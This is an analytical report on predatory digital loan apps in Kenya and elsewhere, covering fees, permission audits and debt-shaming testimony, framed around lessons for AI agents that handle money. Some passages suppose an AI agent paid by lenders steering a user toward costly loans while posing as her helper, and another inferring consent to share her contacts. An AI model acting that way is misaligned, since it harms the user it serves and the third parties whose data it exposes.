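# Predatory digital lending apps and what they teach about AI agents that handle consumer money

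## How loan apps work, and where an AI agent would stand

Digital credit is a small loan that a person applies for, receives and repays by phone. Robinson, Park and Blumenstock (2022), in *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies*, say it differs from older kinds of credit in that nobody meets the borrower, an algorithm decides whether to lend, the money arrives at once, and the lender judges applicants on unusual data, such as how they use their phones. A loan app is a smartphone app whose main purpose is to issue such loans.

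The business began in Kenya and was built on mobile money, which lets customers store and send money through an account with a phone company. Safaricom, the country's largest phone company, opened its mobile-money service, M-Pesa, in 2007. In 2012 Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched M-Shwari, which lends to M-Pesa customers, and similar products followed across Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some lenders in these markets earned the name "predatory". The Central Bank of Kenya says in a July press release, *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026), that its oversight of the sector arose from public complaints about unregulated lenders' high costs, unethical debt collection and abuse of personal information.

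### The loan cycle

After a borrower installs a loan app, it asks for access to the phone's data. On Android phones, each grant of access is called a permission and covers one kind of data, such as contacts or text messages. Text messages are useful to a lender because M-Pesa confirms transactions by text, so the inbox serves as an account statement. The contact list holds the names and numbers of people who have agreed to nothing but whom the loan may affect. M-Shwari skips this step because it runs inside M-Pesa, and Safaricom already holds the customer's payment records.

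The next step is phone-data scoring, which means predicting repayment from phone or mobile-money records instead of a credit history. M-Shwari uses records of mobile-money use. *How to Make Mobile Money and Digital Financial Services Work for Consumers*, by Sommer, Nsengumuremyi and colleagues, reports that non-bank lenders in Kenya often draw on a wider range of data, including telecoms, app, transaction and social media data, and that their terms of use usually let them use the data for other purposes or even sell it. Lenders can also score customers before they apply. Pulse Kenya's *New scoring models push KCB mobile loans to Sh1.5B per day* describes how KCB, a large Kenyan bank, added customers' incoming M-Pesa and bank transfers to its lending rules, which enlarged its pool of already-scored customers and raised their loan limits. The Star (2026) reports that KCB also credits the Hustler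 Fund, a government loan and savings scheme, with supplying data on how people borrow and repay.

If the score is high enough, the lender pays the money into the borrower's mobile-money account, often within minutes. The borrower can spend it from the phone or collect cash from one of the agents who serve M-Pesa customers. (These are human shopkeepers and kiosk owners, and have nothing to do with AI agents.)

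Borrowers repay through the same account. A borrower who misses M-Shwari's 30-day deadline gets another 30 days and is charged a second fee. After 120 days without payment, the lender reports the debt to a credit reference bureau, a company that keeps records of who has repaid and who has defaulted and sells them to lenders. Other products use automatic recovery, in which the lender takes the overdue sum directly from the borrower's mobile-money account. Kutchova, in Malawi, does this and adds a late fee of 12.5% for every 15 days, up to three times. Some app lenders turned to debt shaming, in which they press a borrower to pay by telling relatives, friends or employers about the debt, or threatening to do so.

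Late payment is common. *Kenya's Digital Credit Revolution Five Years On*, from the financial-inclusion body CGAP, describes a 2017 phone survey of more than 3,000 Kenyans. About half of the digital borrowers had paid late at least once, and 13% admitted to a default, though CGAP thought the true default figure might be higher. In a 2021 national survey cited by Sommer and colleagues, 46.3% of people with app loans had defaulted, compared with 22.1% for bank loans. Lenders can still profit when borrowers pay late. Kutchova made a profit despite a 15% default rate, which Robinson and colleagues attribute to the many borrowers who paid late and owed the fees.

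Borrowers who repay can usually borrow again, often a larger sum, while those who default lose access. Exclusion from future loans was the only penalty listed for one Nigerian loan app in the review by Robinson and colleagues, so the prospect of another loan provided much of the incentive to repay that collateral provides at a bank. That prospect also keeps people borrowing. Industry figures for Kenya, reproduced by Sommer and colleagues, show an average of 29 loans in twelve months and a maximum of 278. By 2021 about a third of Kenyan digital borrowers had loans from more than one provider, up from 14% in the 2017 survey, and some took new loans to pay off old ones.

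### Who lends

Partnerships between banks and phone companies came first and remain very large. The bank supplies the licence and the capital, and the phone company supplies the customers, their records and the payment channel. Examples include M-Shwari, KCB M-Pesa and Fuliza, an overdraft that lets M-Pesa customers complete a payment when their balance is too low. Fuliza users may not think of this as borrowing. In 2025 Fuliza led the growth of digital lending at NCBA, which was formed by a merger involving the Commercial Bank of Africa. TechTrendsKE's *NCBA Leans on Digital Loans as Mobile Credit Scales Across Its Business* (2026) puts the digital share of the group's pre-tax profit at 31.9%.

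Independent app lenders raise money from investors and reach customers through smartphones. The best known, Tala and Branch, both operate in several countries. Robinson and colleagues list Tala loans of $10 to $500 over 21 to 90 days, with a fee of 5% to 15% and a further 8% for an extension. Kenya now requires non-bank digital lenders to hold a central bank licence as digital credit providers, under a 2021 law.

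Unlicensed apps do the same business without that permission. Their number is uncertain, but Sommer and colleagues report that the number of Kenyans borrowing from unregulated digital lenders peaked at two million in 2019. They also cite a 2021 study by Kenya's competition authority, which found that four such lenders charged annual rates from 49% to 442%, with an average of 280.5%. Licensing had not yet begun then, so these rates don't show how today's licensed and unlicensed lenders compare.

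The Hustler Fund fits none of these groups. The state subsidises it, and it lends over the same phone networks.

### From a flat fee to an annual rate

Many digital lenders charge a flat facilitation fee on the loan instead of stating an interest rate. M-Shwari charges 7.5% for a loan of up to 30 days, so a person who borrows KSh 1,000 owes KSh 1,075.

There are two ways to turn this into an annual rate. The simple method multiplies the fee by the number of loan periods in a year, which gives 7.5% × 12 = 90%. Someone who borrows KSh 1,000 every month and pays each fee out of pocket pays KSh 900 in fees over the year. The compound method assumes that the borrower adds each fee to the next loan. The debt then grows by a factor of 1.075 each month, or about 2.38 over twelve months, which makes the annual rate 138%. M-Shwari does compound its fees on late loans, because it calculates the second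 fee on a balance that includes the first. After 60 days, the KSh 1,000 has become about KSh 1,156.

The same arithmetic on other fees that Robinson and colleagues list, counting a year as 12 months or 24 half-months, gives the following.

| Loan | Fee | Annual rate, simple | Annual rate, compounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Shwari, Kenya | 7.5% a month | 90% | 138% |
| M-Pawa, Tanzania | 9% a month | 108% | 181% |
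| Kutchova, Malawi | 10% for 15 days | 240% | 885% |
| Loan app, Nigeria | 15–22% a month | 180–264% | 435–987% |

Kutchova's 10% and M-Shwari's 7.5% differ more than they appear to because the loans run for different lengths of time. A flat fee also doesn't shrink if the borrower repays early, so someone who repays an M-Shwari loan after ten days has paid a simple annual rate of about 270%. A 15% fee, the top of Tala's range, comes to roughly 61% a year on a 90-day loan and 261% on a 21-day loan.

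For a single loan, the cost in shillings is more useful to the borrower than the annual rate. Nobody borrows KSh 1,000 for a year on these terms, and KSh 75 may be a reasonable price for getting through a bad week. The annual rate matters for people who borrow month after month and for anyone comparing loans of different lengths.

### The size of the market

By the 2017 survey, five years after M-Shwari's launch, 27% of Kenyan adults, or more than six million people, had taken at least one digital loan. These borrowers were younger and better educated than average, and they borrowed mostly for business needs and daily expenses. Sommer and colleagues report that digital loans made up more than 97% of all loans issued in Kenya between 2019 and 2023, by number.

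The central bank had licensed 281 digital credit providers by 1 October 2026, from more than 900 applications since March 2022, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). The total covers more than loan apps. Licence holders also finance school fees, equipment and businesses, and many lend through USSD short codes, which work on any phone without an internet connection.

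It is not entirely clear how much these firms have lent, because similar totals are described in different ways. The central bank said in a July 2026 release that they "had granted 8.37 million loans valued at Ksh.150.56 billion" as of May. Read literally, that is everything lent since licensing began. But The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026) attributes to the central bank a figure of KSh 153.8 billion (about $1.18 billion) for June 2026 and describes it as the amount borrowers still owed.

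Earlier figures point to the second reading. The roughly KSh 150 billion is almost certainly the amount owed at one moment, so the total lent since licensing began must be a good deal larger. Kenyans.co.ke's *CBK Approves 42 New Digital Lenders, Bringing Total to 195* gives KSh 109.8 billion "granted" as of November 2025. One month later, gross loans outstanding were KSh 110.1 billion, according to Capital FM's *CBK* (2026), which draws on the central bank's annual supervision report. If the November sum were a running total, borrowers would have repaid almost nothing since 2022, on loans that often fall due within weeks. The June figures also fit this reading. Odeny (2025), in *CBK licenses 27 more Digital Credit Providers, raising total to 153*, reported KSh 76.8 billion "disbursed" as of June 2025, which is half of the KSh 153.8 billion outstanding a year later, as the Rio Times headline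 says.

Press reports also disagree about whether the average loan grew in 2025. Capital FM called the average broadly unchanged, while Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341 as more Kenyans borrow for food* reported a 17.4% rise. Capital FM's own figures support Business Daily. The total outstanding grew by 99.6% and the number of active accounts by 71%, to 6.74 million, so the average balance must have grown by about 17%.

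None of this includes the banks. KCB alone lends about KSh 1.5 billion a day by phone. In 2019, Safaricom and its partner banks held over 80% of Kenya's digital credit market, while the app lenders that drew most of the complaints held a smaller share.

### Where an AI agent would stand

Software has made the lending decisions in this market from the start. Kevin Mutiso, who chairs an association of Kenyan digital lenders, points out in allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026) that no credit officer read the applications behind those 8.37 million loans. But a scoring model only takes in data about an applicant and returns a number or a yes or no. An AI agent takes actions, such as comparing offers, negotiating or paying, with limited human input, and it can carry out several steps of the loan cycle in a row.

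Suppose a market trader needs KSh 5,000 by evening to restock her stall, and types this into her phone. A borrower's agent, acting for her, would compare fees over the number of days she expects to need the loan. It might reject an app that requests access to her contacts, or work out that KSh 3,000 would be enough. After she borrows, it could set money aside to repay the loan on the due date.

A lender's agent acts for the firm that lends or collects. Given the same request, it might tell her that she qualifies for KSh 8,000, and a month later it might message her about the overdue balance and negotiate a payment plan.

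An agent can also belong to a platform, such as a shopping service or a payment app, that earns a commission from the lender for every loan it arranges. The trader pays nothing for the agent and it speaks to her as a helper, but the platform earns more when she borrows, and perhaps even more when she borrows from the lender that pays the highest commission. She may not be able to tell it from a borrower's agent by the conversation alone.

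AI agents are difficult to compare with loan apps because the two have different relationships to the borrower. A loan app is a counterparty, on the other side of the contract, and the borrower's fee is the lender's income. People generally know that a lender wants to be paid, even when they misjudge how far it will go. A borrower's agent presents itself as a representative, which gives the borrower a reason to tell it more and check it less. It may also hold a payment mandate, a recorded authorisation that sets out how much it may spend, on what, and until when.

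The lessons that carry over from loan apps to AI agents therefore depend on what caused the harm. If the cause was the conflict of interest between lender and borrower, an agent loyal to the borrower is a remedy, and the lending record is mainly a warning about agents that lenders own or pay. But fast transfers, prices that are hard to compare, and access to far more data than the task needs can be present whichever side the software is on. To the extent that these caused the harm, a borrower's agent could cause it too, even while following the borrower's instructions.

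## What audits of the apps' code found

Every Android app has to declare the permissions it may use, so researchers can check, without asking the lender or the borrower, how much data a loan app is able to take. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) used a method called LoanWatch to check about 434 loan apps from Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. By the researchers' reading of the rules that applied to each app, about half of the officially approved apps declared at least one prohibited permission. A much smaller number sent data off the phone before the user had registered.

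### Permissions and Google's list

An Android app declares its permissions in a file called the manifest. Android grants low-risk permissions, such as internet access, automatically. It prompts the user to allow or refuse those it classes as dangerous, including access to contacts, location and text messages. Once the user allows access, the app can generally use it again without another prompt.

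Google's *Financial Services* policy bars loan apps on the Play Store, the main source of Android apps, from requesting eight permissions. These permissions give access to the contact list, the phone's own number, precise location, photos, videos, the list of installed apps, and the phone's shared storage, which has separate permissions for reading and writing. The ban also covers loan calculators and apps that pass borrowers on to lenders.

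The list had six entries when Google introduced it in April 2023. It did not include a call-log permission then and does not now, although Android Authority reported at the time that the new policy would stop loan apps from accessing call logs.

### Step one: from legal text to permissions

National regulators rarely name Android permissions. They might prohibit lenders from accessing contacts, for example, and someone then has to work out which permissions to prohibit. Two Android security experts first did this by hand, which took several hours per country. The researchers then gave the same regulations to three language models and compared their answers with the experts' lists. GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 covered every prohibited type of data, while Grok 3 missed several. The researchers therefore merged the first two models' lists and had experts check the result.

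The paper's worked example is an Indian rule, although India isn't in the sample because it had no public registry of apps. The rule requires lending apps to "desist from accessing mobile phone resources" such as files, contact lists and call logs. The model derived three permissions from the words "call logs": reading the log, writing to it and monitoring outgoing calls. The same rule allows one-time use of the camera, microphone and location with consent, so the model classified these as conditional. LoanWatch's check of the manifests counts only unconditional bans, since a manifest cannot show whether an app asked for consent at the right moment.

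The table compares Google's list with the unconditional national bans, as Akanji and colleagues interpret them. Indonesia has no column because its rules allow any data with the user's consent.

| Data | Google's list | Kenya | Nigeria | Pakistan | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact list | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Call log | – | Banned | Banned | – | – |
| Text messages | – | – | – | Banned | – |
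| Accounts on the phone | – | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Shared storage, photos, videos | Banned | – | Banned | Banned | Conditional |
| Precise location | Banned | – | – | – | – |
| Installed apps | Banned | – | – | – | – |
| Phone's own number | Banned | – | – | – | – |

The Kenyan column is the least reliable. The paper summarises Kenya's rule as a ban on "contact access for debt collection", but then treats it as a ban on the permissions themselves, whatever the purpose. A Kenyan app that read contacts only to score applicants would count as a violator, even though it may not have broken the rule as summarised.

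### Step two: what the code contained

The researchers collected the apps in July 2025, starting from official registries. They took 342 approved apps from the Play Store and found copies of 93 delisted ones, mostly in online archives. Regulators had struck off the delisted apps or put them on a watchlist. The sample excluded apps that had never appeared on any registry and lenders that operate only through websites.

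LoanWatch counts an app as a violator if its manifest declares any banned permission. The paper reports results against the national rules, Google's policy, and a combined list of every permission that Google or at least one country bans. The "either" column below shows how many apps broke at least one rule that actually applied to them, calculated from the paper's country-by-country breakdown.

| Country | Approved apps | Broke national rules | Broke Google's policy | Broke either | Broke combined list |
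|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 52 | 0 | 26 | 26 | 27 |
| Kenya | 32 or 33 | 13 | 15 | 19 | 24 |
| Nigeria | 191 | 92 | 69 | 95 | 145 |
| Pakistan | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Philippines | 56 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 46 |
| Total | 342 | 141 | 147 | 178 | 251 |

The paper gives a total of 434 apps in some places and 435 in others, and 32 or 33 approved apps for Kenya, but these discrepancies don't affect anything important.

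The choice of column matters more. The paper's most striking figure is 251 of 342 apps, or 73%, but 73 of those apps broke no rule that applied to them, because they declared permissions that only other countries prohibit. For example, Pakistan is the only one of the five countries that bans loan apps outright from reading text messages, yet a Kenyan app that reads M-Pesa confirmations to judge an applicant's income fails the combined list. The 251 are therefore the apps that fail a standard the researchers propose, and 178 of 342, or 52%, is the better estimate of how many approved apps broke existing rules. More than half of the approved apps were Nigerian, so the pooled percentages largely describe Nigeria. Indonesia's zero reflects permissive rules, since half of its apps broke Google's policy.

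Official approval was a poor guide to whether an app's permissions followed the rules. About 41% of approved apps and 51% of delisted ones broke national rules, but approved apps did marginally worse against the combined list. In Pakistan, nine of the 11 approved apps broke the rules, compared with nine of the 28 delisted ones. Regulators may have delisted apps for other reasons, such as abusive collection, which a manifest wouldn't reveal. But they evidently weren't checking manifests before approving apps, though anyone with a copy of an app can do this in minutes.

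A declared permission shows what an app can ask for, but it doesn't prove misuse, because developers sometimes leave in permissions that the app never uses. The researchers therefore examined the code of the 317 approved and delisted apps that failed the combined list. All contained at least one call to a function that handles sensitive data, and all could connect to the internet, as nearly every app can. For a more demanding test, the researchers used FlowDroid, which traces whether data read at one point in the code could reach another point that sends it over the network. It found such a path in 166 apps.

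Location was the most common data on these paths, appearing in 59 apps, followed by stored files in 46. Media files, device identifiers, contacts, text messages and lists of installed apps each appeared in between 8 and 16. Contacts, which a lender needs for debt shaming, appeared in 14. FlowDroid can report paths that never run and miss ones that do, so the count of 14 is uncertain. But it is far below the number of apps that declared a banned permission, so the large violation figures are better evidence of careless or excessive data access than of preparation for shaming.

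### Kenya's apps

Kenya's registry lists companies without naming their apps, so the researchers searched for each company's apps by hand and found 33 (or 32). These apps cover only a small part of Kenyan digital lending, since many of the 153 firms licensed by that year lend without an app. The sample also excludes M-Shwari and Fuliza, and an audit of permissions cannot detect data that a lender gets from a phone company.

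Of the 33 apps, nine broke both Kenya's rules and Google's policy. Another six broke only Google's, all by requesting stored files and some by requesting precise location as well. Four broke only Kenya's, two by declaring access to the call log and two by declaring access to the list of accounts on the phone. The accounts permission shows which services the phone's owner is signed in to, which would do little to help a lender press the owner's relatives for money.

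The remaining 14 complied with both sets of rules, and about eight of these would also have passed the combined list. Akanji and colleagues conclude that lenders can provide digital credit without invasive data access. These apps prove that it is possible, but the audit didn't examine whom they lend to or what they charge. An app that takes little data might lend only to salaried workers with a credit history, and its example would then be less useful for someone without one, such as a market trader.

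### Step three: what the apps sent before registration

To check whether the apps actually used the paths in the code, the researchers ran all 166 on a Huawei Nexus 6P that they had unlocked for monitoring. They used a tool called Frida to record which functions each app called and what it transmitted. Eighteen apps crashed, usually because they detected that the phone was unlocked. The researchers opened each of the other 148, responded to the permission prompts and tapped through the first screens. They stopped before registration, which required real identity documents and phone numbers.

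Many of the apps asked for sensitive permissions as soon as they opened, and shut down or blocked the user if refused. Once they had the permissions, 37 of the 148 apps immediately sent sensitive data off the phone. Of these, 29 sent location data, two sent the list of installed apps, and six sent contacts, text messages, details of images and lists of installed apps from their first screen.

These users had technically agreed, since the data left only after they pressed "allow". But they had not yet applied for a loan or seen what it would cost, and someone who changed her mind at that point would already have handed over the data. If the app was one of the six, the lender could have learned who was in her contact list, even though neither she nor they had borrowed from it.

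The 37 apps are a quarter of those tested, but the researchers tested apps whose code already looked suspicious, so the share among all loan apps is probably lower. They are 8.5% of all 435 apps. That figure is a minimum, because most of the rest never ran on the test phone and because the test ended early. Android loads parts of an app's code only when the user reaches them, so the test could not observe what an app does during a loan application or after a missed payment. The published counts also don't show who received the location data, which may have gone to the lender or to an advertising or analytics company whose code the developer had included.

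The researchers found that none of the 26 approved Indonesian apps that broke Google's policy accessed contacts, call logs, text messages or storage at launch. This is consistent with Indonesia's consent rules, but it doesn't show what the apps did once a user applied for a loan.

### Replacing one source of data with another

Banning a permission works only if no other permission gives access to the same information. The clearest example is the contact list, which Google bans loan apps from accessing. The call log isn't among the eight banned permissions, and according to Google's developer documentation, an entry in it can include a saved name next to the phone number.

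Suppose the market trader from the previous section has 300 contacts and installs an app that isn't allowed to read them. The app requests her call log instead and counts the calls for each number over the past two months. The resulting list begins with "Mum" (61 calls), "Grace supplier" (38), "Sister" (22) and "Landlord" (9), and leaves out the people she never calls. This list is more useful to a debt collector than her contacts because it shows whom she talks to and how often. Akanji and colleagues also point out that call history gives collectors more current information than an address book.

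The audit found 25 approved apps, 23 in Nigeria and two in Kenya, that declared access to the call log but requested none of the permissions on Google's list. This shows that the gap exists, but not that developers deliberately took advantage of it. Showing that would require comparing versions of the same app from before and after Google's ban. The paper counts the paths by which some kinds of data leave the phone, but call logs aren't among them, so it's unclear how many of the 25 apps used the access at all.

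Akanji and colleagues are only partly right to describe the call log and text messages as permissions that Google allows. Google restricts both for every app under a separate policy, which requires developers to declare a permitted use and says Google may remove apps that don't qualify. The policy has long had exceptions, and XDA Developers listed "SMS-based financial transactions" among them in its account of the 2018 rules. The 25 apps were on the Play Store despite the restriction, so either Google had accepted their reasons for requesting access or it hadn't noticed the apps.

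Lenders can also replace banned data with other data openly and legally. Credolab, which sells phone-data scoring to lenders, lists the eight banned permissions in *Google Play Personal Loans Policy* and offers clients a version of its product built on "permitted, stable signals". If the permitted data are less intrusive, this is how a ban should work. A list of permissions isn't enough to tell whether they are, because that depends on what the signals reveal.

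The researchers recommend that Google adopt the combined list, which would stop apps from collecting contacts' phone numbers through the call log. It would also stop Kenyan lenders from reading M-Pesa messages, which are some applicants' only evidence of income. Apps could still use the simplest method, asking borrowers to type in the names and numbers of two relatives, which requires no permission.

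### What happened after disclosure

The researchers sent their findings to Google and the national regulators. Google removed 93 of the reported apps from the Play Store and was still looking into others when the paper appeared. Those 93 apps are separate from the 93 delisted apps, which came mainly from archives. Nigeria's consumer protection commission acknowledged the findings and said it was coordinating with Google.

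Since 93 apps were removed, at least 54 of the 147 that broke Google's own policy were not. It is unclear how many installs the removed apps had, because the paper's abstract gives a total of over 300 million for those 93 apps, while its introduction gives a similar total for all the apps that broke the rules. Removing an app stops new downloads from the store but does not affect data the app has already sent.

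Akanji and colleagues recommend that regulators and Google scan manifests automatically before approving an app, and that registries record a digital fingerprint of the approved version. Without the fingerprint, an outside auditor couldn't tell if a lender had submitted a clean version for review and distributed a different one.

### A smaller audit in Pakistan

In *(Mis-)Informed Consent*, Pervez, Ullah and colleagues (2026) judged apps' permissions by what the apps needed rather than what the law allowed. They examined 50 apps from Pakistan's Play Store in August 2024 and classed 40 as "over-permissioned", meaning that they requested more than one dangerous permission unrelated to their main function. Only 17 of the 50 were loan apps, and the rest included casino games, payment services and a cryptocurrency exchange, so the result isn't a rate for loan apps. The researchers also decided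 for themselves which permissions were unrelated, and a lender would dispute their judgement on text messages. They found that small-loan apps often requested access to call logs and text messages, which agrees with LoanWatch.

The researchers also interviewed 34 factory workers in Lahore, most of whom had trouble reading English, the usual language of Android phones there. Twenty-eight couldn't recall an app ever asking for permission, and even after looking at a printed example, seven said they had never seen such a prompt. Some had probably forgotten, but eight relied on a relative, shopkeeper or other trusted person to install apps for them, and that person would have answered the prompts. Only two workers could read and explain a real finance app's privacy policy.

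App permissions rest on the assumption that people decide for themselves whether to share their data. Someone else often made that decision for these workers, with good intentions. An AI agent that installs apps or accepts terms for its user would also be making that decision for her, so her formal consent would be even weaker evidence of what she understood.

The same researchers had a language model summarise privacy policies in spoken Urdu, then added images of worst cases, such as a stranger tracking the user's home. Most participants moved from confidence to caution. The study measured how they felt about the apps but did not test whether they could tell a safe app from a dangerous one. The researchers acknowledge that such images might frighten people away from legitimate services. Some of the starting percentages for the men add up to more than 100, so the size of the change is doubtful.

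Pervez and colleagues point out another gap. Google's ban applies to personal loan apps and to apps whose main purpose is to arrange loans or credit lines. It may not cover a shopping app that also offers credit, or a general AI assistant that finds its user a loan among many other tasks.

A broader restriction on contacts is due to take effect on 27 January 2027, according to Google's *Policy Deadlines*. Apps built for Android 17 or later will have to use a contact picker, which shares only the contacts the user selects, unless they can show that they need the whole list. Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives* lists the uses for which a developer may claim that need, including personal assistants, which it describes as "AI-driven agents that require deep access to contacts databases".

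## What borrowers say happened to them

An audit can trace a contact list only until it leaves the phone, so evidence about what lenders did with it comes mostly from borrowers, through news reports, four interview studies covering 96 people in total, and two large surveys. The interviews describe how lenders collected debts and why people accepted the terms. The surveys estimate how many borrowers fell behind, but their default rates measure different things. None of these sources gives a reliable figure for how common debt shaming is.

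### How debt shaming works

When a borrower signs up, she grants the lender access to the names and numbers in her contacts. After paying out the loan, the lender sends her reminders by text and phone. For *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, Munyendo, Acar and Aviv interviewed 20 Kenyan users of loan apps. One liked the reminders, but complaints about frequent calls and texts came up 13 times.

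Once the due date has passed, reminders can turn into threats. *'Silicon Savannah' Kenya targets loan apps abusing customer data*, from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site Context, reports that John Bigingi, a Nairobi taxi driver, borrowed KSh 8,200 (about $72) from an app called iPesa and had 14 days to repay. Just after the deadline, iPesa texted him in capital letters, threatening to make 20 calls and send 15 messages to 50 of his contacts at 6 p.m. that day (1,000 calls in total, if it meant 20 to each person). The text ended "Pay now to avoid embarrassment!!!"

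The lender then contacts other people. In Bigingi's case, it called his closest relatives, including his wife and brother, who hadn't known about the loan. Another lender, Opesa, called Susan Njeri's boss and asked him to remind her to pay. Njeri, an accountant, had borrowed KSh 2,300. A woman in the Munyendo study had to apologise to her father-in-law after a lender called him and sent him "countless messages" about her debt of 6,000 shillings.

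Some collectors treat a borrower's contacts as if they were guarantors, people who have agreed to repay a loan if the borrower doesn't. One borrower told Munyendo and colleagues that collectors threaten to deduct the money from a contact's phone, even when the borrower never listed that person as a guarantor. A lender has no claim on someone who never agreed to repay the loan, but a person who gets such a call may not know that.

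Borrowers also reported threats against themselves. Kim and Duvendack (2025), in *Fintech for the poor?*, interviewed 30 people in Nairobi's informal settlements. Lenders had told one man that the police would arrest him, and had threatened to stalk another until he paid. A third borrower believed a lender was calling persistently to stop her from sleeping.

Lenders in India used similar methods. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (Ramesh, Wang and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 29 people who had used instant loan apps. Lenders searched borrowers' contact lists for entries that looked like close relations, and sometimes guessed wrong. In the most serious case, they sent a man's photograph and details of his debt to his friends and family over WhatsApp. He lost friends and then his job, and told the researchers that he had attempted suicide.

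The same interviews help explain why exposure hurts so much. Many of the Indian borrowers had turned to apps so that nobody would find out they needed money. One woman had asked relatives for help with her child's school fees, and they advised her to switch the child to a free government school. An app seemed to offer a loan without that humiliation, but borrowers lose their privacy when the lender calls their relatives.

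Kevin Mutiso, who chaired the Kenyan lenders' association, apologised for borrowers' "horrible experiences" but told Context that only a handful of "rogue" lenders were responsible. He may have been right about the number, but even a handful could reach a great many people. iPesa and Opesa each had more than a million downloads on Google Play. Neither answered Context's request for comment.

### What borrowers understood

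Munyendo and colleagues held their interviews in July 2021, by phone or WhatsApp. They identified eight common loan apps, each used by at least two of the participants and downloaded at least 500,000 times. All eight asked for access to contacts, text messages, location and storage, and seven also asked for access to the telephone. (Google banned loan apps from accessing contacts two years later.)

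Almost all the participants worried about access to their contacts, and 17 of the 20 expected the lender to call or text those people after a default. They had learned this from experience or from other borrowers, since the apps' privacy policies didn't mention it. They understood other permissions less well. Twelve couldn't say why a lender would want access to storage, and one joked that the money wasn't going to "eat up" the space on the phone. Several said that storage or telephone access didn't concern them because they didn't know what it was for, so their lack of concern doesn't mean they approved.

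The researchers recruited participants through social media and word of mouth. Of these borrowers, 85% had at least a bachelor's degree, three-quarters had jobs as employees, and half had a technical background, so they were not the poorest borrowers. If they had trouble understanding permissions, borrowers with less schooling probably did too.

Kim and Duvendack spoke to a poorer group. Twenty-two of their 30 participants ran small businesses such as kiosks and tailor's shops, seven did casual work, and only one had a formal job. Of the 27 who answered a question about personal data, 40% said no lender had asked permission to access it. Some may have forgotten being asked, as some of the factory workers in Lahore probably had. Others may have been right, because the study also covered mobile loans from banks, and services like M-Shwari never show an Android permission prompt.

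### Consent under financial need

Half of the participants in the Munyendo study said they were uncomfortable with the permissions but would grant them anyway to get the loan. One said, "when you need money, you won't care about privacy issues". Another feared that refusing would mean no loan.

Lenders have drawn a different conclusion from the same behaviour. Munyendo and colleagues quote Shivani Siroya, the founder of Tala, as saying that customers had no privacy concerns because they willingly granted access to their data. But pressing "allow" shows only that a borrower would rather give up the data than go without the loan. She might still have chosen a lender that didn't ask for her contacts, but she couldn't show that by switching between the eight common apps, because they all asked for the same four kinds of access.

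Many borrowers interviewed in India felt grateful to the apps, and some compared them to a friend in need. They saw handing over data as proof of good faith, and thought that only someone who intended to cheat would be afraid to do it. One woman compared it to collateral. People pledge papers for a home loan and gold for a gold loan, she said, so "digitally we have to pledge all our information". The comparison explains why the request seemed fair to her, but data differs from gold because the lender can keep a copy of her contact list after she repays. A Kenyan participant complained that his app gave him no way to delete his data.

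Interviews may overstate how much borrowers value privacy, because people often express concern about it when a researcher asks and then trade it away for a small convenience. Munyendo and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about general concerns before they brought up permissions, but stated concerns still don't reliably predict what people will choose. A better test would offer borrowers two otherwise identical loans, one that requires access to their contacts and a slightly more expensive one that doesn't. None of the four interview studies did this. They show that consent is weak evidence of acceptance, but not how much borrowers would pay to keep their data private.

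A borrower's agent that learns her preferences from her past behaviour could repeat the lenders' mistake. If she has granted contact access to five loan apps, the agent might conclude that she doesn't mind and grant it to a sixth.

### People who agreed to nothing

Even if borrowers gave fully informed consent, the problem would remain, because much of the harm falls on third parties. Bigingi's brother got no loan and was never asked for his consent. Clearer privacy notices would not have helped him, since he would never have seen them.

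Lenders have a case for involving other people, because they take no collateral and lose the whole loan if a borrower disappears. Small-scale lending has long relied on social pressure, for example in the Kenyan savings groups called chamas, whose members contribute to a common fund and borrow from it. But chama members have joined the group and know its rules. Participants in the Munyendo study made a similar distinction. Some accepted that a lender might check or call a guarantor, but the most common objection to lenders accessing borrowers' contacts was that those people had nothing to do with the loan.

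Asking the borrower to type in a few names is less intrusive than copying the whole contact list, but the people named still haven't consented. Kim and Duvendack report that lenders ask for relatives' names and numbers at sign-up, which lets them argue that they obtained the numbers legally.

Borrowers can do little to protect their contacts once a lender has the list. *Terms and Conditions (Do Not) Apply* (2025), a study based on interviews with 17 Kenyans aged 18 to 91, found that younger people bought extra phone numbers to escape harassment, while older ones ignored the calls. One man gave up mobile loans and went back to borrowing from his chama. These tactics spare the borrower some calls, but they don't protect relatives whose numbers the lender already has, and a lender that can't reach the borrower may have more reason to call them.

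All this evidence about third parties is second-hand. The four studies interviewed people about their own use of loans and other financial services, and did not seek out those who received the calls. It is therefore unclear how often the relatives and employers felt threatened, paid the debt themselves or blamed the borrower.

### What the default rates measure

Published default rates for Kenya range from about 11% to 86%, mainly because they measure different things. The Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey* (2024), a national survey run with the statistics bureau and a development organisation, covers loans of every kind. It separates borrowers who paid nothing from those who paid late or missed a payment.

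Spriggs and Kipkemboi (2024), in *Financial Health*, describe a phone survey of 2,693 borrowers in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, India, Kenya and Tanzania. They work for the GSMA, a trade body for mobile operators, some of which profit from digital credit. Their survey found that Kenyan borrowers took out an average of 29 loans a year. Capital FM's *One in six Kenyans default on loans, report* gives an industry estimate based on amounts of money rather than numbers of people.

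| What the figure counts | Whose loans | Year | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid nothing at all | All Kenyan borrowers | 2021 | 10.7% | Central Bank of Kenya |
| Paid nothing at all | All Kenyan borrowers | 2024 | 16.6% | Central Bank of Kenya |
| Paid late or missed a payment | All Kenyan borrowers | 2021 | 45.8% | Central Bank of Kenya |
| Paid late or missed a payment | All Kenyan borrowers | 2024 | 37.2% | Central Bank of Kenya |
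| "Default", probably including late payment | Mobile loans from banks | 2021 | 50.9% | Kim and Duvendack |
| "Default", probably including late payment | App loans | 2021 | 46.3% | Kim and Duvendack |
| At least one loan late, part-paid or in default in 12 months | All Kenyan borrowers | 2024 | 86% | Spriggs and Kipkemboi |
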